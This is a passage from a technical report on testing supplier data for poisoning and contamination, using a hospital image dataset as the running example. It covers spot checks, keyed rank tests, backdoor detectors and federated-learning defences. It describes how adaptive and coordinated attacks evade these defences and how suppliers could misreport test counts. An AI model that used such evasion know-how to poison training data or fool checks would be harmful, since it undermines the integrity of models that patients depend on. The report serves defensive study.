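The remedy is to test the data actually delivered. The supplier first hands over all the data, or at least commits to its exact contents, and the hospital then picks photographs at random to test. The order matters because a supplier that knows which photographs the hospital will inspect can leave those clean. Random selection also stops a supplier from submitting its 40 most ordinary photographs as a sample.

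Such a re-test works well against a large switch. If 30 percent of the delivery consists of outliers that the score catches, a hospital that tests 40 randomly chosen photographs will reject the delivery about two times in three. The re-test is much less effective against a few poisoned items in a large dataset.

Suppose a delivery of N items contains K poisoned ones, and the receiver inspects n items at random. The probability that the inspection includes at least one poisoned item is approximately

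1 − (1 − n/N)^K.

The table gives this probability for 250 poisoned items in a million. The last column shows the probability of detection if an inspector recognises only one poisoned item in ten.

| Items inspected | Includes a poisoned item | Inspector recognises one |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 22% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 92% |

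For a fixed number of poisoned items, the chance of inspecting at least one depends on the share of the delivery that the receiver inspects. Inspecting 1 percent gives a 92 percent chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned items, whether the delivery has a million items or a billion, but for a billion items the receiver must inspect ten million.

A test of the contaminated fraction cannot replace recognising individual poisoned items. In a random sample of 10,000 items, about 1,000 clean ones would look odd at a cut-off of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 30. The two or three poisoned items would be too few to detect against that variation. Detection would be difficult even in a test of all million items. Suppose all 250 poisoned items fall in a region that holds 1 percent of the receiver's distribution P0. A million clean items would put about 10,000 there, with a standard deviation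 of 100, so the poison would raise the count by 2.5 standard deviations. That is just detectable, but only if the receiver already knows which region to check and exactly how much of P0 it contains.

If an inspection finds a poisoned item, the receiver should reject the delivery or screen all of it. Removing only that item is not enough, because after an inspection of 1 percent of the delivery, about 99 percent of the poison is still in the uninspected part.

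### When the supplier knows the test

Every test reduces a dataset to a few numbers, and a supplier that knows which numbers can try to keep them within the expected range. Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2020) give a simple example in *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks*. They drew a million values from a normal distribution centred on zero and a million more that were all either −15 or 15, far from nearly all of the first million. The Mann–Whitney test, a standard rank test, found no sign of a difference between the two sets (p = 0.99).

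This test checks whether the values in one sample tend to rank higher than those in the other. Half of the second sample ranked at the bottom and half at the top, so its average rank was ordinary. The Sum version of the conformal contamination test has the same weakness when the threshold is zero, because it is closely related to this rank test. If the raw value served as the outlier score, half of the conformal p-values would be near 0 and half near 1, with the same average as clean data. The Storey-type test would reject this sample, since half of its values would look odd, compared with a tenth in clean data. But that test uses only which side of the cut-off each data point is on, so it can miss other differences.

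Cheng and colleagues propose a *keyed* test. The receiver chooses a random polynomial, keeps it secret, and applies it to both samples before ranking them. Samples from the same distribution still share a distribution after the transformation, so honest data should pass as often as before. Poison designed to balance the original ranks will probably not balance the new ones. For instance, squaring turns both −15 and 15 into 225, which ranks above all the clean values. The receiver repeats the test with several secret polynomials and combines the p-values with Stouffer's method, which converts each one to a standard normal score and adds the scores.

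In their experiment, the clean data came from a standard normal distribution, and the poisoned data took only the values −q and q, with q set to 3, 2, 1 or 0.5. They compared samples of 50 points, used nine random polynomials of degree 4, and ran 1,000 simulations for each value of q. The combined p-values stayed close to zero for the poisoned samples and did not appear to change much for honest ones.

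This shows that the idea can work, but the setting was very favourable because the data had one dimension and every point in the tested sample was poisoned. If only 10 percent of a sample of 50 were poisoned, the rank statistic would shift by less than one standard deviation, even if a secret polynomial placed every poisoned point above the clean ones. A key can reveal a hidden difference between two distributions, but it does not make a small amount of poison easier to detect.

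The choice of polynomials also matters. Cubing does not help because it keeps −15 ranked lowest and 15 ranked highest, and Cheng and colleagues warn that very extreme poison can survive every polynomial of odd degree. Their experiment allowed only −1, 0 and 1 as coefficients. At most 39 of these polynomials work differently, because adding a constant or reversing all the signs does not affect a two-sided rank test. That is enough for a demonstration, but a supplier could check its data against all of them, so a real system would need a much larger family. Stouffer's usual formula also assumes independent p-values, but these all come from the same two samples. The receiver could get an exact error rate by running the whole procedure as a permutation test.

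A hospital can likewise pick its outlier score at random and keep the choice secret. The conformal guarantee still holds, because it applies to any score the hospital fixes without looking at the suppliers' data. How much this helps depends on how differently the scores treat the poison. In the comparison by Vejling and colleagues, only two of 14 scores could detect blurred photographs, so a score picked at random from the 14 would have missed the blur six times in seven.

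A test also becomes less secret as it is used. Cheng and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alternate between sending data and observing the trained model, because each observation may reveal whether the receiver accepted a poisoned item. Pass or fail decisions also reveal information about the test. If a hospital tells rejected suppliers which photographs failed, it treats honest suppliers more fairly but helps dishonest ones learn how the score works.

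### Does it help the poisoner to see the clean data?

A malicious supplier can usually see the clean sample before choosing how to corrupt it, which makes it an adaptive adversary rather than an oblivious one. In theory, how much this helps the supplier depends heavily on the statistical task.

| Task | Does adaptive corruption cost the receiver more samples? |
|---|---|
| Estimating the mean of normal data in many dimensions | No, apart from constant factors |
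| Testing whether that mean is zero | Yes, if there are enough dimensions and computing time is unlimited |
| Telling two fully known distributions apart | Hardly, compared with oblivious corruption at a slightly higher rate |
| Estimating how many different values a distribution can take | Yes, sometimes roughly the square of the number |
| Any task on data with finitely many values | At most a polynomial increase, which also depends on how many values there are |

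The first two rows come from Canonne and colleagues. To estimate the mean of d-dimensional normal data to within a distance δ, a receiver needs about d/δ² points against either adversary. Testing whether the mean is zero or at least δ away from it takes fewer points, and here the adversaries differ. Against an adaptive adversary that corrupts a share ε, the requirement is about

max(√d/δ², dε²/δ⁴),

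ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, their formulas give about 10,000 points against either adversary when d is 10,000. When d is a million, they give about 215,000 points against an oblivious adversary and a million against an adaptive one. The hundredfold gap mentioned earlier in the report appears only above roughly ten billion dimensions. The images in the retinal simulation had 2,352 numbers each, where these settings give no gap at all.

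Even where a gap exists, the hospital may be unable to use it, because the method that needs fewer points against an oblivious adversary takes an impractical amount of computing time. Canonne and colleagues found a fast method that needs only as many points as an adaptive adversary requires, and they give strong evidence that no fast method can use fewer, even against an oblivious adversary.

The third row comes from Vallinayagam and colleagues. For some pairs of distributions, a tiny increase in the corruption rate ε makes the required sample much larger, even when the receiver knows the new rate. Very light corruption, however, changes the required sample by at most a constant factor.

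Blanc and Valiant give an example in which the receiver needs far more samples if the adversary is adaptive. A distribution is uniform over an unknown subset of a million possible values, and the receiver wants to estimate the size of that subset. About 1,000 samples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, if an oblivious adversary removes some of the data. The receiver needs about a million if the adversary is adaptive. A natural way to estimate the size is to count how often values repeat, but a sample of 1,000 has so few repeats that an adversary who sees them can delete them all. A hospital would face the same problem if it tried to use repeat patients to estimate how many people a supplier's photographs came from.

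None of these tasks is the same as testing a contaminated fraction. In the Storey-type test, though, a supplier that sees its batch and replaces r photographs can directly raise the number of normal-looking ones by at most r. In a batch of 40, a few replacements can be enough to pass. With a very large calibration sample, four could raise the count from 26 to 30 and the p-value from 0.013 to about 0.2. Schrab and Kim's kernel test keeps its error guarantee under such adaptive changes but, as described earlier, has much less power.

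Blanc and Valiant showed that random selection by the receiver reduces this advantage. The hospital has to draw a random sample from the delivery anyway, so it gets some of this protection without extra work, although their guarantee requires far more data than a hospital could obtain. Random selection does not help against poison that looks normal or is too rare to appear in the sample.

### Detectors built for poison

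A general outlier score measures any difference from the reference sample, whereas a poison detector can test specifically for traces that a backdoor leaves. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent detector for images that needs only a small set of clean reference pictures.

The receiver first trains a classifier on all the suspect data, even though this may give it a backdoor, and records the classifier's internal features for each picture. The method then approximates each picture's features with a weighted average of the features of clean pictures with the same label, and subtracts this average from the picture's features. A large remainder may only mean that the picture is unusual, so the method looks for a shift in the same direction across many pictures with one label. If one label's shift stands out from those of the other labels, the method flags the pictures that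 lie beyond a certain limit along that direction, which is based on the clean pictures.

With 30 clean pictures per label, the method caught more than 99.5 percent of poisoned pictures on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of clean ones, on each of three standard image collections. After the researchers removed the flagged pictures and retrained the classifier, the backdoors worked less than 1 percent of the time on average, and accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of what it was when they removed exactly the poisoned pictures. A general outlier score would probably do far worse. A hospital with 100 graded photographs would have about 20 per grade, which is almost enough for the clean set.

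These results do not cover very rare poison, since poison typically made up 1 or 5 percent of the data in the main experiments. In CIFAR-10, one of the three collections, 1 percent is 500 of the 50,000 training pictures, enough to form a visible group. The method also assumes that the attacker targets a single label, because it finds that label by comparing it with the other labels.

Some detectors come with a limited mathematical guarantee. The one in *RPP* (2026) covers only triggers above a minimum size. *RPP* argues from experiments that smaller triggers usually fail as attacks anyway, but this is not part of the guarantee.

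There is less evidence on attackers who know the filter. Halder and colleagues cite work from 2017 and 2018 that emphasised how hard it is to defend against poison that adapts to the defence. Those studies are now mainly of historical interest, but the problem remains. Yang and colleagues included attacks designed to evade detectors. One of them makes poisoned pictures blend in with clean ones in the classifier's internal features, which many older detectors use. The average detection rate over all twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 was above 99.5 percent, so the rate for each attack must have been at least 94 percent. However, these attacks were designed against earlier defences. The researchers tested an attack designed against their own method separately, and the averages do not include it.

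Because the number of poisoned items an attack needs is nearly constant, even a very good filter is less reassuring. A filter that catches 99 percent of the poison lets through 250 items out of 25,000, and one that catches 99.5 percent lets through 250 out of 50,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all of the poison, and consider it more practical to check a deployed model's actions before it takes them.

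Souly and colleagues point out that the receiver has one advantage, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the receiver can then inspect both the data and the trained model. A hospital that keeps every delivery of photographs, with a record of who sent it, can scan them again when a better detector appears.

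## Can a supplier be tested when its data are never shared?

In federated learning, suppliers keep their photographs and send only changes to a shared model, so the hospital can test those changes but has no photographs to score, inspect or store. Recent detectors catch crude sabotage but miss subtler attacks, and they do not measure a supplier's contamination factor. The hospital can still test that factor if each supplier scores its own photographs and reports a single number, but it then has to check that the number is true.

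### What the hospital sees in one round

Suppose the hospital coordinates the ten suppliers itself. It sends each of them the current model, which is a long list w of adjustable numbers. Supplier k trains the model on its own photographs, obtains a new list w_k, and returns the *update*

Δ_k = w_k − w.

The hospital adds a weighted average of the ten updates to w, and the next round begins. In the usual method, federated averaging, a supplier's weight is proportional to the number of photographs it says it has. If every supplier reports 40 photographs, each has a weight of 10 percent. If one falsely reports 400 instead, its weight rises to 53 percent.

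The hospital therefore receives only one list of numbers per supplier and round.

### Why an update is not a sample of data

An update summarises many photographs at once. In the simplest case, the supplier takes one training step using all its photographs, and its update is proportional to their average gradient. Let G₀ be the average gradient of inliers and G_k that of the supplier's outliers. The expected average is then

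(1 − π_k) G₀ + π_k G_k = G₀ + π_k (G_k − G₀).

The contamination factor π_k affects the average gradient only through its product with the difference between the outliers' mean gradient and G₀. If 5 percent of the photographs are outliers and the difference is 10 units, the average shifts by 0.5. If half are outliers and the difference is 1 unit, the average also shifts by 0.5. Even a hospital that knew G₀ exactly could not tell these two suppliers apart. Outliers whose gradients average G₀ do not shift the average, so the hospital cannot detect them. In the raw-data setting, 40 photographs give 40 separate scores, and the hospital can count how many are odd.

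Honest updates also differ from one another because suppliers have different patients. More photographs make these differences clearer because they reduce the random variation around them.

A malicious supplier can send any list of numbers without having any photographs, in which case its contamination factor is undefined. The null hypothesis of a test on updates is therefore that an honest supplier could plausibly have sent this update, rather than π ≤ π_th. A rejection does not establish contamination, and a supplier with badly contaminated photographs can pass.

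### Comparing updates with one another

The most common substitute for a reference sample is the set of updates from the other suppliers. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) presents such a test for federations without a central server. A committee of four to six other suppliers judges each update. Each member compares the update in two ways with the median of the other updates that member holds.

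In one comparison, the committee member divides the length of the change in each of the model's four parameter blocks by the median length among the other updates. The update fails if at least two of the four ratios are below 0.1 or above 2.5. The other comparison uses the cosine of the angle between the update and the median update, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The update fails if the cosine is below −0.1. Abed and colleagues set all these limits by hand, so the test has no preset type I error rate.

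In the simulation, 20 hospitals, four of them malicious, trained a model with about 1.66 million parameters to recognise nine kinds of colon tissue over 50 rounds. The kinds of tissue were unevenly spread among the hospitals. The table gives the results in percent. "Random noise" and "reversed sign" are crude attacks that ignore the other suppliers. The last three attacks use knowledge of the honest updates to keep the malicious updates close to them.

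| Attack | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Model accuracy, no defence | Model accuracy, PoCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.5 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Random noise | 93.0 | 0.3 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
| Reversed sign | 91.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 77.2 |
| Fang | 7.5 | 4.6 | 76.8 | 76.4 |
| Min-Max | 5.0 | 0.7 | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| LIE ("a little is enough") | 0.0 | 0.1 | 77.0 | 76.7 |

The poisoned LIE updates had an average cosine of 0.69 with the median direction, while honest updates in the same runs averaged 0.23. Because the poisoned updates were closer to the median direction, a stricter limit on the cosine would reject honest suppliers first.

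Crude noise is also harder to detect when it is weaker. When Abed and colleagues halved the noise from the level in the table, the share of malicious updates rejected fell from 93 to 13 percent. They argue that noise too weak to detect does no significant harm, and accuracy in their experiments supports this. The three subtle attacks also did little harm, with or without a defence.

That result does not hold in other settings. In *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a LIE attack by only 10 percent of the suppliers cut an undefended model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images from 82.0 to 37.1 percent. Accuracy is also a poor measure of the harm from a backdoor.

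PoCQ's low false-alarm rate matters because a federation tests every supplier in each round. At a rate of 0.5 percent, an honest supplier has about a 22 percent chance of at least one rejection in 50 independent rounds. The system therefore does not remove a supplier after one rejection. Each supplier's reputation score starts at 0.5, and three rejections in a row lower it below the limit of 0.1, which triggers a temporary suspension. It would take six in a row to suspend a supplier with a perfect score of 1. Permanent removal requires proof that the supplier broke a rule, for example by copying another supplier's update.

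Across the five attacks, PoCQ suspended 8 of 20 malicious hospitals and 4 of 80 honest ones, so a third of the suspended hospitals were honest. Unlike the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, PoCQ does not limit the expected value of this share.

An honest supplier's risk of rejection also depends on what the others send. When eight of the 20 hospitals reversed the sign of their updates, the system rejected 11 percent of honest updates. With ten such hospitals, it rejected 96 percent, and accuracy fell to 13 percent, because the median often pointed the wrong way. By contrast, in the conformal contamination test with a score fixed in advance, other suppliers do not affect a supplier's p-value.

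### Averages that resist outliers

*Robust aggregation* limits the damage from unusual updates without identifying who is malicious. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines two widely used rules.

To compute the *trimmed mean*, the server takes each parameter separately, drops the β largest and β smallest values, and averages the rest. With ten suppliers and β = 2, it averages the middle six values.

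*Multi-Krum* scores each update by summing its squared distances to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where N is the number of suppliers and f is the assumed maximum number of malicious ones. The server averages the updates with the lowest scores. If it always keeps eight out of ten, it drops two honest suppliers in every round in which all ten are honest, so the type I error rate in those rounds is fixed at 20 percent.

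Discarding suppliers' updates can reduce accuracy when their data differ. Abed and colleagues found that, without any attack, plain Krum, which keeps a single update, reached an accuracy of 45.5 percent, compared with 77.6 percent for ordinary averaging, because no single hospital had representative data. The trimmed mean reached 76.9 percent without an attack. When malicious hospitals reversed the signs of their updates, it reached 67.7 percent, no better than ordinary averaging under the same attack, even though the researchers had supplied the number of malicious hospitals.

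### Using suppliers known to be honest

Clustering methods don't exclude a fixed number of suppliers. An early example, *AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016), aims to detect suppliers who mislabel their own data. It looks for parts of the uploads where the suppliers form two clearly separate groups, and treats the smaller group as suspicious. The distance that counts as "clearly separate" must be set for each dataset, and the method needs most suppliers to be honest.

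Zhang and colleagues use a few suppliers that the server already knows to be honest, rather than the majority, as the reference. The server reduces each update to its positions along the two directions in which the updates vary most, then groups updates that lie within a set radius of each other. It sets the radius from the distances between the known honest suppliers' updates. Five such suppliers give ten distances, and the recommended setting uses the second smallest. The server keeps the group that contains the known honest suppliers or lies nearest to them. A second round of clustering is meant to recover honest updates that the first left isolated.

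On CIFAR-10, with 20 suppliers of whom 60 percent were malicious, the method kept accuracy at 80.7 percent under the LIE attack. Ordinary averaging reached 16.8 percent, and a recent clustering method that relies on an honest majority reached 16.6 percent. The clustering method had reached 80.4 percent when 10 percent of the suppliers were malicious. In a separate experiment, against an attacker who knew the rule, accuracy was 97.5 percent with 10 percent malicious suppliers and 94.7 percent with 60 percent. A trusted reference helps with updates for the same reason it helps with photographs.

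These figures measure accuracy, not how many honest suppliers the method excluded, and the method's radius does not limit that number. In principle, the server could limit it by ranking a new supplier's distance score among those of N known honest suppliers, just as the hospital ranks a photograph among its calibration photographs. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so a test at the 5 percent level needs at least 19 known honest suppliers. These suppliers would also have to be exchangeable with the honest suppliers under test, so a few large partner hospitals would be a poor comparison for rural clinics.

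### Suppliers that act together

Most detectors look for updates that stand out, but malicious suppliers can coordinate so that their updates don't. Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, simulated 40 to 300 suppliers. Between 5 and 45 percent of them were malicious and followed instructions from a common coordinator that knew the server's defence.

One of the defences, MUD-HoG, tracks each supplier's updates over time. When 45 percent of suppliers were malicious and the attack started in round 10, it missed more than 84 percent of them on handwritten digits. Even with 10 percent of suppliers malicious, accuracy fell from 91.4 to 67.5 percent on digits, and from 69.9 to 10 percent on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing.

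Coordination was important to the attack. On pictures of clothing, accuracy stayed below 35 percent when 10 percent of the suppliers were malicious and had one coordinator. When three coordinators divided the same suppliers, accuracy recovered to nearly 75 percent. Knowing which defence was in use mattered less. An attack designed for MUD-HoG also defeated ordinary averaging, the trimmed mean and another defence when a fifth of the suppliers were malicious, though Krum partly recovered after about 20 rounds.

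Shaaban and colleagues propose a detector that compares each supplier's gradient with a prediction based on its previous one. The server makes this prediction by adding to the previous gradient an estimate of how it should change as the model changes. It averages the distance between the predicted and actual gradients over several rounds. If the suppliers' average distances form two clusters, it excludes the suppliers in the cluster with the larger distances. After the server had excluded suppliers and repaired the model, accuracy on digits returned to about 92 percent, even when 45 percent of suppliers were malicious. The study reports accuracy and computing time, but not how many honest suppliers the detector excluded.

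The clustering rule has no error guarantee, and honest suppliers could form two clusters if small clinics send more erratic updates than large hospitals. The prediction also works for any fixed set of data, because it uses only the relation between a gradient and the model's parameters. In theory, a supplier that trains faithfully on the same wrongly graded photographs in every round would therefore look consistent.

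### Letting other suppliers try the model

An update's effect on a model's answers may be more informative than the update's length or direction. *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a scheme in which other suppliers measure this effect on their own data. The server averages several updates into a trial model and sends it to a few randomly chosen suppliers that did not contribute to it. Each supplier reports, for every class, whether the trial model classifies that supplier's data correctly. The server gives less weight to trial models that receive more adverse reports.

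The suppliers answer only yes or no for each class. Reporting how many examples the model gets right would be more informative, but Zhao and colleagues rejected this because a malicious supplier could report an arbitrarily large number to help a poisoned model. The scheme also requires each class to appear in several suppliers' data. If only one clinic has photographs of a rare condition, nobody else can check how its update affects the model's classification of them.

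Abed and colleagues compared their own method with two systems of this general type, VBFL and LBFL. In VBFL, committee members retrain each submitted model on their own data and vote according to the change in accuracy. When no supplier was malicious, VBFL rejected 10 percent of honest updates on unevenly spread data, even at the most lenient setting at which training worked. It rejected 40 percent on evenly spread data at its published setting. LBFL rejected 81 percent on unevenly spread data and 50 percent on evenly spread data.

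VBFL's detection of random noise also varied with the data, from 51 percent of noisy updates when the data were uneven to none when they were even. In the even case, retraining on representative data repaired the damage before the committee member measured it. These results come from a study that promotes a competing method, but they show how much the type I error can vary when private accuracy measurements determine the vote.

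The hospital can do better by testing the model on its own held-back photographs. It compares the model's answers before and after adding a supplier's update, and counts only the photographs on which the answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the update does no harm on average, each such change is for the worse with probability at most one half. Suppose 12 answers change and 10 get worse. If the update did no harm on average, the probability of 10 or more getting worse would be at most about 0.019, so the hospital can reject the update at the 5 percent level. This is the classical sign test, and its type I error guarantee holds for samples of any size, provided the photographs are independent and were not used in training or in earlier decisions.

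The sign test checks whether an update reduces accuracy on P0, which may matter more to the receiver than the contamination factor. But it will usually miss a backdoor, and it needs fresh photographs in every round, so a hospital with 100 will soon run out.

### Detectors trained on gradient statistics

A detector can also learn from public data what honest training looks like. *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) trains an isolation forest, an outlier score that also works on photographs. It calculates nine statistics of the gradients, such as the mean, standard deviation and skewness, for each small batch of training pictures. It then summarises each statistic over all the batches with five numbers, giving 45 numbers per model.

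To judge a submitted model, the other suppliers run it on public pictures, calculate the same 45 numbers and use the forest to classify the result as normal or anomalous. The suppliers take over the server's role and accept an update if more than half of them vote for it. The test uses the forest's own cutoff, which is not calibrated on a sample to give a chosen type I error rate.

In the experiment, 50, 100 or 150 simulated suppliers trained a model to tell cats from dogs. A quarter were malicious and had wrong labels on 35 percent of their pictures. After the first few rounds, the detector caught about 95 to 100 percent of the malicious updates. Its F1 score, which combines this detection rate with the share of flagged updates that were malicious, was mostly 70 to 75 percent. At these rates, around four in ten flagged updates would come from honest suppliers. With 100 suppliers, that is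 roughly 15 to 21 of the 75 honest ones.

An isolation forest trained on the public pictures learns how gradients behave for that collection, so an honest hospital with different patients may look anomalous. An unrepresentative reference sample causes the same problem, but here the receiver cannot look at the rejected supplier's photographs to find out what is different about them.

All these recent experiments simulated suppliers by dividing up public datasets, so they give little indication of how often a working federation would reject an honest member. Shaaban and colleagues describe the four defences they defeated as published research algorithms, not products in use.

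### What privacy protection hides

An update can reveal information about the photographs behind it, so federations may protect the updates too. The common protections make testing harder.

*Secure aggregation* lets the server learn the sum of all updates but no individual one. In a simple version, each pair of suppliers agrees on a secret list of random numbers. One adds the list to its update and the other subtracts it. Every update then looks random to the server, but the random numbers cancel in the sum.

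The server can no longer calculate a supplier's length ratio or cosine, or its distance from another supplier, so comparisons between individual updates work only if the suppliers build them into the protocol. Testing the sum of the updates is a poor alternative. If honest updates vary independently with a standard deviation of s in some direction, the sum of ten has a standard deviation of about 3.2s. A malicious shift of 3s might stand out in a single update, but it is less than one standard deviation of the sum. Even if the sum looks wrong, the server cannot tell who is responsible.

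Zhao and colleagues average several updates before testing them, to reduce communication. The same grouping would offer a compromise under secure aggregation, because the server could learn and test the sum for each small group. Smaller groups make a malicious update easier to detect but also reveal more about each member.

Under *local differential privacy*, each supplier adds random noise to its report before sending it, so that changing one photograph can alter the probability of any given report by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. Before adding the noise, suppliers usually shorten very long gradients so that no single photograph has too much influence.

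PoCQ is best at catching a crude attack that adds random noise to an update, but privacy protection also adds random noise. If every supplier adds similar noise, the median update length rises and a noisy update no longer stands out. The direction of an update also becomes less informative. Suppose all honest updates are identical except for privacy noise five times as long as the update itself. If a supplier reverses its update before adding noise, the result has a cosine of about −0.07 with the median of five others, which passes PoCQ's limit of −0.1. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when every supplier adds such noise, backdoors become weaker, but existing defences also remove honest and poisoned updates almost indiscriminately.

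### Reporting a count instead of photographs

The Storey-type test uses a supplier's photographs only to obtain T, the number that look normal, and the supplier can calculate T itself. The hospital sends it the scoring software and a cut-off, the fourth-lowest score among the hospital's 40 calibration photographs. The supplier scores 40 of its own photographs, chosen at random, and reports how many score above the cut-off. If the answer is 26, the contamination p-value is 0.032, the same as if the hospital had scored the photographs itself. If the supplier reports truthfully, the error guarantee still holds and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can be applied without changes.

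The Quantile version also needs only one number from the supplier. With i₀ = 27, the supplier reports its 28th-highest score, and the hospital ranks that score among its own calibration scores without revealing a cut-off. The Fisher and Sum versions need either all 40 of the supplier's scores or a total that the supplier can calculate only if the hospital discloses its calibration scores.

A count is much easier to protect with noise than an update of a million numbers. Changing one photograph changes T by at most 1, so a supplier can achieve ε = 1 by adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The count already varies by about 2.5 between batches. With a very large calibration sample and a score that catches every outlier, a 5 percent test adjusted for the noise has a power of 0.76 against a supplier at π = 0.3, compared with 0.77 without noise. The loss is small partly because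 the noiseless test has to use a whole-number limit, so it rejects a borderline supplier only 3 percent of the time instead of 5.

Secure aggregation would hide too much, because the hospital would see only the total of these counts and could test only the average contamination factor. If one supplier had a factor of 0.5 and the other nine were clean, the average would be 0.05, which is within a threshold of 0.1.

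Sending out the scoring software creates two risks. Wang and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes infer from a model whether a particular record was in its training data, so the software may reveal something about the hospital's own patients. A dishonest supplier can also use the software to check in advance which photographs will pass.

The hospital can fit a one-class score using only its own photographs. A classifier score also needs the suppliers' photographs, but federated learning can train it without moving them. It is safest for each supplier to use some photographs for fitting and a separate random sample of 40 for the test. The score is then fixed before the test begins, so acceptable suppliers remain protected against being wrongly flagged, however the training went. A malicious supplier could still poison the score so that certain outliers look normal, which would reduce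 the test's power.

Using the same photographs for fitting and testing is riskier, because training must then treat the hospital's calibration photographs and the suppliers' photographs alike. A single gradient step on the combined data meets this requirement, because the gradient is a sum over all the photographs and does not depend on who holds which. Training usually runs several passes at each supplier, which violates the requirement because the result depends on which photographs are grouped together.

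A federation must also decide whose P0 to use. Vejling and colleagues stress that their setting differs from federated learning because they want a model suited to one receiver, whereas a federation usually wants one that works for all its members. Ten hospitals with different patients have different target distributions, so a supplier that passes against one hospital's P0 may fail against another's. The hospitals would have to agree on a common reference sample before a count meant the same thing to all of them.

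### Checking what a supplier reports

A supplier may exaggerate T to stay in the federation. If it finds 26 normal-looking photographs but reports 31, the p-value rises from 0.032 to 0.34. A test that accepts such reports unchecked protects honest suppliers but has no power against ones that lie. Similar concerns led Zhao and colleagues to use yes-or-no votes, and Zhang and colleagues to ignore the number of examples suppliers claim to have.

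One remedy is a spot check. Before the hospital chooses what to inspect, the supplier publishes a *hash* of each photograph and its score, a short digital fingerprint that would no longer match if the supplier later changed either of them. PoCQ uses hashes in this way for updates. In the example, the supplier has misstated five of its 40 scores. If the hospital or an independent auditor inspects ten photographs at random, it has a 78 percent chance of finding at least one false score. However, this check requires the supplier to show a quarter of its test photographs to an outsider.

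Encryption can avoid this disclosure. Under secure multi-party computation, the supplier would enter its photographs, and the hospital would enter its scoring model and cut-off. The protocol would reveal only the count, or only whether the supplier passes, and the supplier could not misstate a score. After scoring, the test requires only 40 comparisons with the cut-off and a lookup in a table of 41 p-values.

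Scoring takes the most computation, because every photograph has to pass through the model in encrypted form. Wang and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, requires heavy computation. Carney and colleagues use it only to add up votes.

A simpler score would require less computation. Logistic regression on images of 2,352 numbers each needs about 94,000 multiplications for 40 photographs, far fewer than a deep network. But it was one of the scores that could not detect blurred photographs. A hospital that chooses a score because it requires little computation under encryption may therefore be unable to detect some kinds of contamination.

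Encryption also cannot show that a supplier trains on the photographs it enters in the test. A supplier could keep 40 clean photographs for the test and train on others, and the hospital could not catch this by testing the training data, because it never receives them. Abed and colleagues mention FedPoP, which uses cryptographic proofs to show that a supplier did train, but they add that it cannot distinguish training on legitimate data from training on corrupted data. To rule out such a switch, the supplier would have to commit to its whole training set before the hospital draws the test photographs, and prove that each update came from that set.
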